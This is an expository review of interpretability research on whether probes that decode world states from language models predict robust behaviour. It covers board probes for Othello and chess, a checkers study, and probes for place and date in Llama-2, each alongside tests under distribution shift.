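# Whether Probed World-State Representations Predict Robust Behaviour in Language Models

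## World states, probes and what it means to predict behaviour

Probing is a technique for finding out what information a neural network carries. Researchers record the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to read a chosen fact from them. They have used probes on language models, and on smaller networks of the same design, to read the current position in a game of Othello or chess, or the location of a city. A board position is an example of a world state, the set of facts that determines what can come next in a domain. People often take a successful probe as a sign that the network has learned how its domain works. They therefore expect the network to cope with situations that its training did not cover, but that inference is uncertain.

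In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every step along the shortest route. A probe correctly identified which of 4,580 intersections the model was at 91% of the time, and 99% of the model's routes between new pairs of origin and destination were valid. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the model's steps with other legal ones that still left a way to the destination. The share of valid routes fell to 69% when each step had a 1% chance of being replaced, and to 8% when the chance was 10%.

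The collapse seems odd because a detour leaves the streets where they were, so a model that had an accurate map and used it would find another route. The figures don't show whether the model lost track of its location after a detour or kept track of it and still chose badly.

### What the network computes

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a unit of text such as a word or part of a word. It does this by assigning a probability to every token that might come next. The same task applies to game transcripts. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on transcripts of the board game Othello. The model's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc.

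The network first turns each move in the transcript into a vector of 512 numbers. Eight layers then process these vectors in turn. At each point in the transcript, a layer computes a new vector using only the previous layer's vectors at that point and earlier ones. A final step converts the eighth layer's vector into a probability for each of the 60 squares. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the move that followed and adjusts the network's weights to raise that move's probability. The network receives no board or rules, and it starts without the information that C4 and B4 are neighbours.

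The activations are the vectors passed between the layers. Any information Othello-GPT computes about the board position must be in them, because the final step has no other input.

### Why a list of moves is not yet a board

Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and Black begins. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. All the trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player who cannot move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

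*Rules and notation*, a chapter from an Othello strategy guide, labels the columns a to h from left to right and the rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5. If Black plays f5, the white disc on e5 lies between black discs on d5 and f5, so it turns black. If White then plays d6, the black disc on d5 lies between white discs on d4 and d6, so it turns white.

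A program that recorded only who played where would miss both flips. It would get every occupied square right and still have the wrong board:

| After f5, d6 | Black discs | White discs | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| With flips | e4, e5, f5 | d4, d5, d6 | c3, c4, c5, c6, c7 |
| Without flips | d5, e4, f5 | d4, e5, d6 | c4, d3, d7, e6 |

Only c4 appears in both lists of moves. Ignoring the flips therefore gives a mostly wrong list of legal moves two plies into the game, although a model that happened to choose c4 would appear to make no mistake. Tracking the colours also takes more steps as the game goes on, because a disc can change colour many times. For example, if White had answered at f6 instead, e5 would have turned white again.

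Li and colleagues make the same distinction mathematically. A weighted sum over the moves is enough to tell whether a square is occupied, but the colours of the pieces are in general a nonlinear function of the transcript, so a network that represents them must have computed more than a weighted sum.

### How a probe reads the board

To build a board probe, researchers run the trained network on many games and store its activations. They label each activation vector with the true board position, which an ordinary program computes from the moves. Then they train the probe on these labelled examples without changing the network.

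For one square, a linear probe computes softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the vector of 512 activations and *W* is a table of weights that turns it into three scores. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities for empty, black and white. A nonlinear probe computes softmax(*W*₁ReLU(*W*₂*x*)). The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, and this extra stage lets the probe detect combinations of activations that no single weighted sum can express. If the fact is a quantity, such as a city's latitude, researchers fit a regression instead and usually report *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

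A probe with hundreds of weights per class can memorise examples, so its score has to come from data not used to fit it. Li and colleagues split their pairs of activations and square labels at random, fitting on 80% and reporting errors on the other 20%. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a more recent study of an Othello-GPT model, uses a typical set-up. It fits a linear probe after each of the eight layers to assign each of the 64 squares to one of three classes, and tests the probes on 1,000 held-out games with 58,000 positions. The classes are empty, mine and theirs, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move.

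A random split puts the same sort of game in the training and test sets, so the held-out games are new to the probe but not unusual. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Elan Barenholtz, a psychologist at Florida Atlantic University, holds out whole continents as well, because a random split of map data tests a probe on new places from familiar countries. A high score on a random split shows that the fact is decodable (a probe can read it) for inputs like those in the sample.

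A probe can also decode information that the network doesn't use. Researchers add the probe themselves, and nothing in its training requires the network's later layers to use the same information, or to use it in the same way.

### Competing definitions of a world model

Researchers do not agree on what a world model is. One demanding definition is an internal representation of the world state and of the rules by which it changes. Some researchers require only a representation of the state, and others judge a network only by its behaviour.

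The oldest notion of a world model is about simulation. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also describes models that predict the outcomes of candidate actions. By that standard, a network must represent the current board correctly and also be able to work out what the board would look like after a move.

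Arguments about chatbots have used looser language. The essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* contrasts two views. In the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, a network learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, while the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati credits "approximate retrieval" from memorised training data. Neither phrase comes with a test. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) gets closer to one by requiring that a world model recover, in a non-trivial way, the hidden variables that generate the data. For Othello, those variables would be the contents of the squares.

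Much then depends on what "non-trivial" means, which the most careful of the internal definitions addresses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, splits the network into *f*₁, which turns the input into activations, and *f*₂, which turns the activations into the output. An observation function α produces the input from the world. In Othello, that input is the list of moves. The activations contain a world model if a simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, computes from them what a simple function φ would compute directly from the world, so that φ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ α. In Othello, this means that decoding the activations gives the same answer as inspecting the real board. Researchers have to fix in advance which functions count as simple, because a sufficiently complicated *g* could itself perform the computation being credited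 to the network.

That basic condition is easy to meet by accident, so the three researchers add further tests:

- A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function reads the same facts straight from the input. With linear functions, the occupancy of Othello squares fails this test and the colours of the discs pass.
- It is *emergent* if no comparably simple function recovers it from the output. A network whose task is to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment somewhere, and finding it there is no surprise.
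- It is *causal* if some aspect of the output, such as whether the top move is legal, depends on it. It is causally *complete* if it fixes the whole output.
- It is *local* if all this holds only for some states of the world. The three suspect that general-purpose systems will offer nothing better.

The causal test matters most for behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose activations consist of two blocks. The first contains a perfect world model, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first block would be perfectly accurate, yet we would learn nothing from it about what the network does. Their equations need to hold only approximately, so they also allow for a network in which a world model explains part of the behaviour and brittle rules of thumb produce the rest.

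Their definition covers states but not actions, and it deliberately ignores accuracy. They point out that a lookup table could give perfect answers about noughts and crosses, but it would be unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

Others define the term by behaviour. Vafa, Chen and colleagues treat a domain as a finite set of states with a fixed rule for moving between them. A model recovers the domain if, after any history, it gives non-negligible probability to all the valid continuations and no others. The lookup table would pass this test. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how a model adapts to new tasks. The model is given a small set of examples whose labels depend only on the state, such as a 0 or 1 assigned at random to each Othello position, and then labels new inputs. Two move orders that lead to the same position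 should receive the same label, and different positions should typically receive different labels across many such tasks.

They have good reason to distrust an ordinary probe here, because the same activations can support many readings. Both the full board and the set of legal moves, which is a coarser description of the same position, may be decodable from them. A probe recovers whichever description the researchers train it to recover, so it does not show which one shapes the model's guesses on a new task.

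A system can therefore satisfy either the internal or the behavioural definition without satisfying the other. A model with a board representation it doesn't use meets the basic condition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg but can still fail on a new task. A large enough lookup table behaves perfectly without any meaningful representation. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn combines the two definitions. He holds that a system understands a property of its target when it has an adequate internal model, a stable link between that model and the target, and reliable predictions that come from the model. He treats such understanding as a matter of degree.

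The choice of definition affects which questions remain open. If only representations that transfer to new tasks count as world models, then world models are robust in that respect by definition, and their robustness can't be an empirical finding. A definition that requires only decodability leaves the link to behaviour as an open empirical question.

### Three readings of "predict"

The claim that a decoded state predicts behaviour can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be worth little for another.

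The case-by-case version of the claim is about individual outputs of a single model. For every test position, researchers can record whether the probe decodes the board correctly and whether the model's top move is legal. If the illegal moves are concentrated in positions where the probed board is wrong, the probe could be used to warn of them. The match will never be perfect, because a wrong board can still yield a legal move, as with c4 above, and the probe sometimes misreads activations that later layers use correctly.

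Applied across models, the claim is that models with better-decoded states also behave more robustly. To test this, researchers would score models that differ in size or training data with the same probe and the same behavioural test, then check whether the two scores rank the models similarly. Such a relation would help someone choose between two models, but it would not show which positions either model will fail on. Establishing it takes more than a handful of models, and a correlation could be mistaken for a causal link, because longer training may raise both scores independently.

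The claim of most practical interest is that a good probe score on familiar inputs predicts good behaviour under shift, when the inputs are unfamiliar. As Freeborn notes, a model that predicts accurately only within the narrow range of its training data may fail badly in a new setting. Each use of "unfamiliar" needs to be specified, because a forced detour and a change in the rules depart from a model's training in quite different ways, and success with one does not guarantee success with the other. The probe can also fail under shift if the network starts to arrange its activations differently, so a falling probe score on unfamiliar inputs could reflect a failure of the probe or a failure of the model to represent the world state.

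A strong result in one sense of "predict" can coexist with a null result in another. Suppose that every illegal move a model makes in ordinary games coincides with a misread board. Misreadings would then identify every illegal move in those games, but we would still not know how often the model misreads the board in other kinds of games.

### Compute, encode, use

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the standard account of Othello-GPT as two steps, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then predicts legal moves from it. For questions about robustness, it helps to divide the first step. On a new input, the network must compute the right state, encode it in a form that its later layers can read, and use it to produce the output, regardless of what it did on earlier inputs.

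After f5 and d6, the network could fail in three separate ways. It might miss the flip on d5, and any later step that relies on the board would then repeat the mistake. It might compute the colour of d5 but fail to pass it to the layer that needs it. Or it might represent the board perfectly but produce its output in some other way, such as by recalling which moves tend to follow this opening. The last fault is hard to notice in ordinary play because the remembered moves are legal. A forced detour from the usual moves would expose it, because the remembered moves would no longer fit the position. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) calls representations "inert" when a model has encoded them but cannot use them for a further task.

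A probe score is evidence about whether a model encodes the world state. It is also indirect evidence about whether the model computes that state, at least when the state is not already easy to read from the input, because the model must have worked out any correct board found in its activations. To test whether the model uses the state, researchers need to edit the representation and see whether the output changes to match. Behavioural tests involve computation, encoding and use together, so a failure alone doesn't show which of them went wrong.

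## Board positions decoded from Othello and chess models

The best-known evidence that a network can work out a board position from a list of moves comes from Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose legal moves at random. They trained another on expert play, using four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games and holding back the rest for testing.

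Across every step of the held-out Othello games, the model trained on synthetic games predicted an illegal top move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the model trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the low error rates, because a version trained on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

Checking only the top move is a lenient test because the model also assigns probability to other squares. *From States to Dynamics* measures the total probability that the synthetic version assigns to illegal squares, averaged over 1,000 games. This total grows during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. The weakness would show up if a program sampled moves from the model's probabilities, but rarely if it always played the top move.

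### Linear probes fail and nonlinear probes succeed

Li and colleagues trained a linear and a nonlinear probe on the output of each of the eight layers to label a square as empty, black or white. The linear probes' error never fell below 20.4% for the model trained on synthetic games or 23.6% for the one trained on championship games. The best linear probe on a network with random weights had an error of 26.7%, so training had added little that a linear probe could read.

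The nonlinear probes, by contrast, got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong on the synthetic version and 9.4% on the championship version, compared with 25% to 26% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a complicated probe may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. The comparison with a random network partly answers this worry, because that network's activations also carry some information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probe could recover little of the board from them. But the comparison doesn't rule out that a trained network might supply useful partial results from which the probe computes the board.

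Li and colleagues also found that probe accuracy depended on how many moves had passed since a square's contents last changed. Probes of moderate size were most accurate for squares that had changed an intermediate number of moves earlier, and less accurate for squares that had changed very recently or long before. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the model takes time to register a change and later begins to lose that information.

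### Mine and theirs

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same synthetic model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 held-out games, compared with at most 75.0% for their linear probes with black and white labels.

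The new labels, "mine" and "theirs", suit the task because Othello-GPT has to predict moves for both players. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, point out that the side it plays depends on the length of the transcript. The rule for a legal move is the same for both sides, so a network that encodes "mine" and "theirs" can use one procedure on every turn. If it encoded black and white instead, it would need two procedures or an extra step to check whose turn it was.

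The opening f5, d6 from the previous section shows why this made the original linear probes fail. The move f5 turns the disc on e5 black, and d6 leaves it black. The disc is "theirs" after f5, when it is White's turn, and "mine" after d6, when it is Black's turn. If a weighted sum of the activations is high when e5 is mine and low when it is theirs, a high value means black on Black's turns and white on White's turns. A linear probe computes only a single weighted sum, so it can't switch between these meanings. A nonlinear probe can, by combining the value with information about whose turn it is, so it succeeded even with the less natural black and white labels.

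The failed probes' scores fit this explanation. About 47% of squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that located every disc but guessed its colour at random would be right on about 74% of squares. Linear probes trained on black and white labels scored close to this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that they scored lower than a simple baseline board on which discs never flip.

Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer model on random games and found the same contrast. Their probes labelled at most 75.8% of squares correctly with the old labels and 99.5% with the new ones. The table gives the percentage after each layer.

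| Probe and labels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Nonlinear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Linear, mine/theirs (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

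The gradual rise suggests that the network computes the board state over several layers. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer, but the colours of the discs take more layers to compute. They could also decode which discs the latest move had flipped, most accurately in the later layers.

Some evidence for the mine/theirs encoding doesn't depend on probes. A transformer's attention heads carry information from earlier points in the transcript to the current one. Nanda and colleagues found heads that draw only on the current player's moves and others that draw only on the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their own model and found that almost every head in the third and fourth layers was one of these two types.

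### Misread boards and legal moves

An accuracy of 99.6% per square means about one mistake for every four 64-square boards. The probe must therefore misread at least 0.4% of boards, which would happen if it got every square wrong on those boards and made no mistakes elsewhere. The same model's top move is illegal in only 0.01% of positions. If the two sets of test games are comparable, at most one misread board in 40 comes with an illegal top move. A misread board is therefore a weak predictor of an illegal move in ordinary random games, although illegal moves might still be more common on misread boards than on others.

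The link between board and move is weakest late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe had all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the model's leading predictions were exactly the legal moves. They obtained each layer's predictions by applying the network's final step to it. If the model derives its moves from the board, the correct board should appear first. From about move 30, however, the correct moves began to appear first, and this became more common as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, the probe decoded no fully correct board at any layer.

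The legal moves may come before the full board because the model doesn't need every square to find them. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only 90% of the squares, and then with only the squares that make each legal move legal. The moves still often came first.

They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move. They couldn't tell whether the model leaves its representation of the board incomplete because these rules work, or relies on the rules because it fails to complete the representation. Editing the represented board still changed the model's moves in late positions, so the model was still using it at least partly.

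*From States to Dynamics* finds that the probability placed on illegal moves is highest in this same stretch of the game. Less accurate board decoding therefore coincides, on average, with more probability on illegal moves, but long games might independently make the board harder to decode and legal moves harder to predict.

Comparisons between models are just as hard to interpret. The model trained on championship games has a less accurate board and makes more illegal moves than the one trained on synthetic games, but it also trained on far fewer games and on games of a different kind. Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller models on random games. A model with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, compared with over 99% for the larger models. Probes on the first layer were about equally accurate whether the model had one, four or eight layers, but the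 eight-layer model refines its board in later layers, which the one-layer model lacks. The board decoded from the one-layer models also had no causal effect on their moves.

### Seven language models and "unsupervised grounding"

Othello-GPT is a small network trained only on Othello games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven established language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the same two collections of games. They trained each model both from scratch and from a version pretrained on text. When the models were trained on all the synthetic games, each one's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Pretraining on text often made the results worse.

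Their figures also help explain the gap between the two versions of Othello-GPT. When the seven models were trained from scratch on the full championship collection, between 3.6% and 5.7% of their top moves were illegal. With 200,000 random synthetic games, somewhat more than in the championship collection, the range was 13.6% to 21.2%. Synthetic games are therefore not better training data game for game, at least when each model is tested on the kind of game it was trained on. The synthetic version's near-perfect record seems to depend on the large number of games in its training data.

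Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes because they can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a model arranges its information as a whole. They therefore compared models with one another, using a technique from machine translation. They ran two models on the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's. In the supervised form of the test, the procedure is given which activations belong to the same point in the same game. The unsupervised form works without this information by training the map against a second network, which is trained to distinguish converted activations from genuine ones, and then refining the map using the best-matching pairs.

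The score is the average cosine similarity between the converted activations and the real ones, which is 100% when the two always point in the same direction. Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" in their abstract, but the unsupervised scores for the pairs they list range from 72.6% to 97.2%.

They take these scores as strong evidence that the models have learned the layout of the board. However, the score measures whether two models arrange the same games in a similar pattern, without comparing either model to the actual board. Two models could do that because both track the move number or which squares players have used, and they could even share the same mistakes.

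The models behind the listed scores had also trained on only 20,000 games. The highest score, 97.2%, was for agreement between BART and Mistral on synthetic games. They agreed this closely even though, at that stage, BART's top move was illegal 31.7% of the time and Mistral's 34.4%.

In the examples Yuan and Søgaard show, the square whose vector was closest to that of the predicted move was also next to it on the board, although the training data does not specify which squares are neighbours.

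None of these experiments tests unfamiliar positions, because the test games came from the same two collections as the training games. Even a score of 99% would show agreement between the models only on familiar kinds of play.

### Chess: asking the model where the pieces are

Chess has more kinds of pieces and more complicated rules than Othello. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test, without training a probe, how well a model tracks the position. The paper writes each move as a starting square followed by a destination, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. If a researcher gives the model a game followed by "f1", the model's next token is its prediction of where that piece will go.

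In one example, a white bishop on f1 has five legal destinations. If the model answered g1, it might have tracked the wrong type of piece on f1. An answer of g2 would suggest that it had failed to track the white pawn on that square.

They trained the model on 200,000 games between people and tested it on 1,000 positions from unseen games in the same database. When the prompt named the piece the player actually moved next, the model gave a legal destination 97.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for other pieces that could have moved. The researchers attribute the drop to training on games in which players make sensible moves, since the other pieces often had no sensible move available. With only 15,000 training games, the two figures fell to 74.0% and 65.5%.

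Toshniwal and colleagues trained another model with the piece's letter added to 15% of the moves, so that they could prompt it directly for a piece's location. Given the letter for a knight, this model should name a square that holds a movable knight. It named a correct square 100% of the time for the type of piece that moved next and 99.6% of the time for other types. It gave a legal destination for 97.0% of the pieces that moved next and 93.1% of other pieces. It was therefore better at locating pieces than at moving them legally, though a legal move also depends on whether other pieces are in the way.

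These tests have an advantage over a probe because they use the model's own output. But as with other behavioural tests, an illegal move might come from an incorrect representation of the board or from a tendency to predict common moves.

### Chess probes for the board and for skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, examined the internals of two models, one with eight layers and one with 16, that he had trained on 16 million Lichess games in standard chess notation. The models predicted one character at a time, so they had to learn that several characters make up a move. The eight-layer model's moves were legal 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer model's 99.8%.

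A linear probe classified each of the 64 squares as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece from either side, which made 13 classes. Following the mine/theirs finding, Karvonen trained separate probes for White's turns and Black's. The best probes labelled 99.1% of squares correctly for the smaller model and 99.6% for the larger one, compared with about 75% for networks with random weights. The result also showed that a model doesn't have to be trained on random games for its board to be decodable, since people had played all the training games.

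Human games, unlike random ones, reflect the players' skill, so Karvonen could test whether the models represent it. He trained a probe to tell whether White's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 88.6% of the time for the smaller model and 90.5% for the larger, compared with about 70% for random networks. The board was easiest to read at the sixth of the smaller model's eight layers and the twelfth of the larger model's 16, but skill was easiest to read at the last layer. Karvonen hypothesises that the model works out the board and a range of possible moves while it estimates skill, and that the estimate then influences which move it selects.

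Researchers have since extended such probes to general-purpose models. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) describes 737 linear probes for chess information in Qwen and Mistral models that had no extra chess training.

*Chess-World-Model* (2026) instead trains networks to output the full position after every move. This is a good way to compare how well different designs track a state, but it is unsurprising that the board can be decoded from networks trained to output it.

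### Checkers: similar boards, very different play

In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) repeated the experiment with checkers and got weaker results. They trained an eight-layer model on 22,607 games between people. The best linear probe labelled 86.6% of the 32 playable squares correctly, compared with about 76% for a model with random weights.

The board could be decoded equally well from a second model, trained on 16 million random games, with a best score of 87.2%, but this model could hardly play. The researchers had each model write 100 games and counted the legal moves before the first invalid character. The model trained on human games produced 4,808, compared with around 100 for the one trained on random games.

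The count is strict because a single bad character ends a game, and some of the failure could come from errors in writing the notation. Even so, the difference between the two models did not show in their probe scores. Joshi and colleagues call their measure a weak signal of a world model.

### The same kinds of games throughout

Each board probe in these studies was tested on the same kind of games it was trained on. Li and colleagues split their positions at random, so positions from a single game could appear in both the training and test sets. Karvonen trained his probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. The model had not been trained on either set, but both came from the same source as its training games.

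Balogh and Jelasity (2026) studied 24 chess models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Where they added a probe after training, they fitted it on games from the model's own training set, and in most of the models the decoded board had no causal role in the predictions.

Karvonen had his models play the chess engine Stockfish, at its weakest setting, from positions reached by 20 random moves. The larger model won 16.7% of these games, compared with 69.6% of games with a normal start. When he applied his skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as played by weak players.

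His explanation is that bad moves in the game led the model to predict more of them, as it would in a game between beginners. If he is right, the model may still have represented the position of every piece correctly. Its play would have collapsed because of what it inferred about the players' skill, and even a perfect score from a board probe would not have predicted the collapse.

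## Places and dates decoded from language models

Othello and chess models train only on moves, but general-purpose language models train on ordinary text, including descriptions of places and events. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a probe could decode locations and dates from such models. They assembled six datasets of names, each with a known location or date. The world places came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and each had at least 5,000 page views over three years. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines appeared in the New York Times between 2010 and 2020.

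They ran every name through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, and saved each layer's activations at the last token of the name, where the model has read all of it. They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

Each row of *A* holds the activations for one name, and the matching row of *Y* holds its latitude and longitude, or its date. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise examples using the 4,096 to 8,192 activations for each name.

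The table gives *R*² on held-out names, from a layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
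| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones and sometimes did worse, so a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information. Scores were high except for New York, where *How High Is 0.6?* finds that the spelling of the names alone predicts locations about as well as the 70B model's activations do.

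Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made almost no difference to the probe's scores, which suggests that the model retrieves the location whether or not it is asked to. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name, the study's closest test of an unfamiliar input, lowered the scores markedly. Writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less. For headlines, reading the activations at a full stop added after the last word improved the scores.

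### One map or many labels

A probe can score highly on world places even if the model doesn't represent where they are. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a hypothetical model that has a separate feature for each country but no information about where any country lies. A probe could weight each country's feature by that country's latitude, and would then place every French town in the middle of France. The probe would have learned the geography from its training labels, and the model would have supplied only the fact that the town is French.

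Barenholtz calculated that a probe placing every location at the average position of its country would have an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes.

To test whether the model encodes locations and dates themselves or only labels such as country and century, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year left out, then tested them on the missing block. If the model had only country labels, the probe would have no weight for the missing country and so could not place its towns. Gurnee and Tegmark also left out whole types of entity, such as all books, in case the model encodes the dates of books and songs separately.

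They measured the drop with what they call proximity error. For each name, this is the share of the other names whose predicted positions fall closer to its true position than its own prediction does. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. The results for the 70B model were:

| Dataset | Block in training data | Block left out | Type in training data | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
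| World places | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| News headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubled the error for that country, though the error stayed far below chance level. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They added that the model might instead have a hierarchy of labels that cross national borders, which would also help the probe place an unseen country.

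Date probes generalized much better. The error barely rose when a probe dated works from a decade missing from its training data, which would not have been possible if the model had only a separate label for each decade. The error rose more when a type of work was missing. This seems to come from a shift in the predicted dates as a whole, because the probe still put the works in roughly the right order.

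Placing countries left out of the probe's training data was the hardest part of the test, and model size made little difference to it. The error was 0.170 for the 7B model and 0.164 for a model ten times larger, even though *R*² improved with size.

Barenholtz repeated the analysis on Llama-2-7B with larger blocks missing. Leaving out a whole continent reduced *R*² to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always guessing the average position. Leaving out a fifth of the historical figures, all from one block of consecutive years, reduced *R*² from 0.78 to 0.19. The median error was 509 years for the earliest block and 337 for the latest, compared with 97 to 133 for the three in between. The probe therefore predicted dates much better between those it was trained on than beyond them. Leaving out a continent often requires the probe to extrapolate in the same way, so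 it is a harsher test than leaving out a country.

He also found that, within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53 when he removed everything in the activations that a linear function of the country could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest. The new probe used the same weights for all countries, so Llama-2 seems to arrange places along directions that different countries partly share. Country labels alone could account for most of the original score, but they can't explain this arrangement within countries.

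*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found a similar mixture. An ordinary probe predicts latitude itself. Modell's method also searches for the functions of latitude and longitude that the activations predict best, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For US places in Llama-2-7B, it found three broad features that were much easier to predict than the many others. After Modell rotated the top 32 features to make each as localised as possible, many picked out single states. The equivalent features for songs, films and books separated the decades. The model therefore encodes both something like a map and something like a set of labels, and a single *R*² for latitude mixes the two.

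### Neurons for space and time

None of this shows that the model uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark say so, and add that the probe might be combining simpler features that the model actually uses. They therefore looked for individual neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Several of these neurons tracked location or date by themselves, across all the entity types in a dataset. One in the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. No one had trained these neurons to predict coordinates, so the pattern can't have come from training the probe.

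The researchers then intervened on a few of these neurons. They gave the model prompts saying that a named work "was written in 19" and held the 0.77 neuron at a series of fixed values. Changing the value changed which decade the model predicted. In a second experiment, they set one neuron at a time to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places where its next-token prediction worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten were about climate. In the worst case, the probability of the correct token, part of a climate classification, fell to about an eighth of its former value. For another space neuron, the correct next word was "Europe" in five of the ten.

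Gurnee and Tegmark call these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. Their experiments show that some predictions depend on neurons aligned with the probe, but a list of the ten worst cases doesn't show how often the model relies on those neurons. A neuron that responds to tropical places might also help the model make predictions about climate without being part of a map. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, went further by editing the spatial representations of two other models, which changed the models' performance on a geographic task.

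### A stored fact instead of a changing state

Lisbon's latitude is the same in every document, so a language model can learn it during training and recall it when the name appears. The model has no state to update, whereas an Othello network has to work out the board from the moves. Of the three steps of computing, encoding and using a state, computing is therefore mostly recall here. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that the representations they found are not a dynamic world model and call them ingredients of one.

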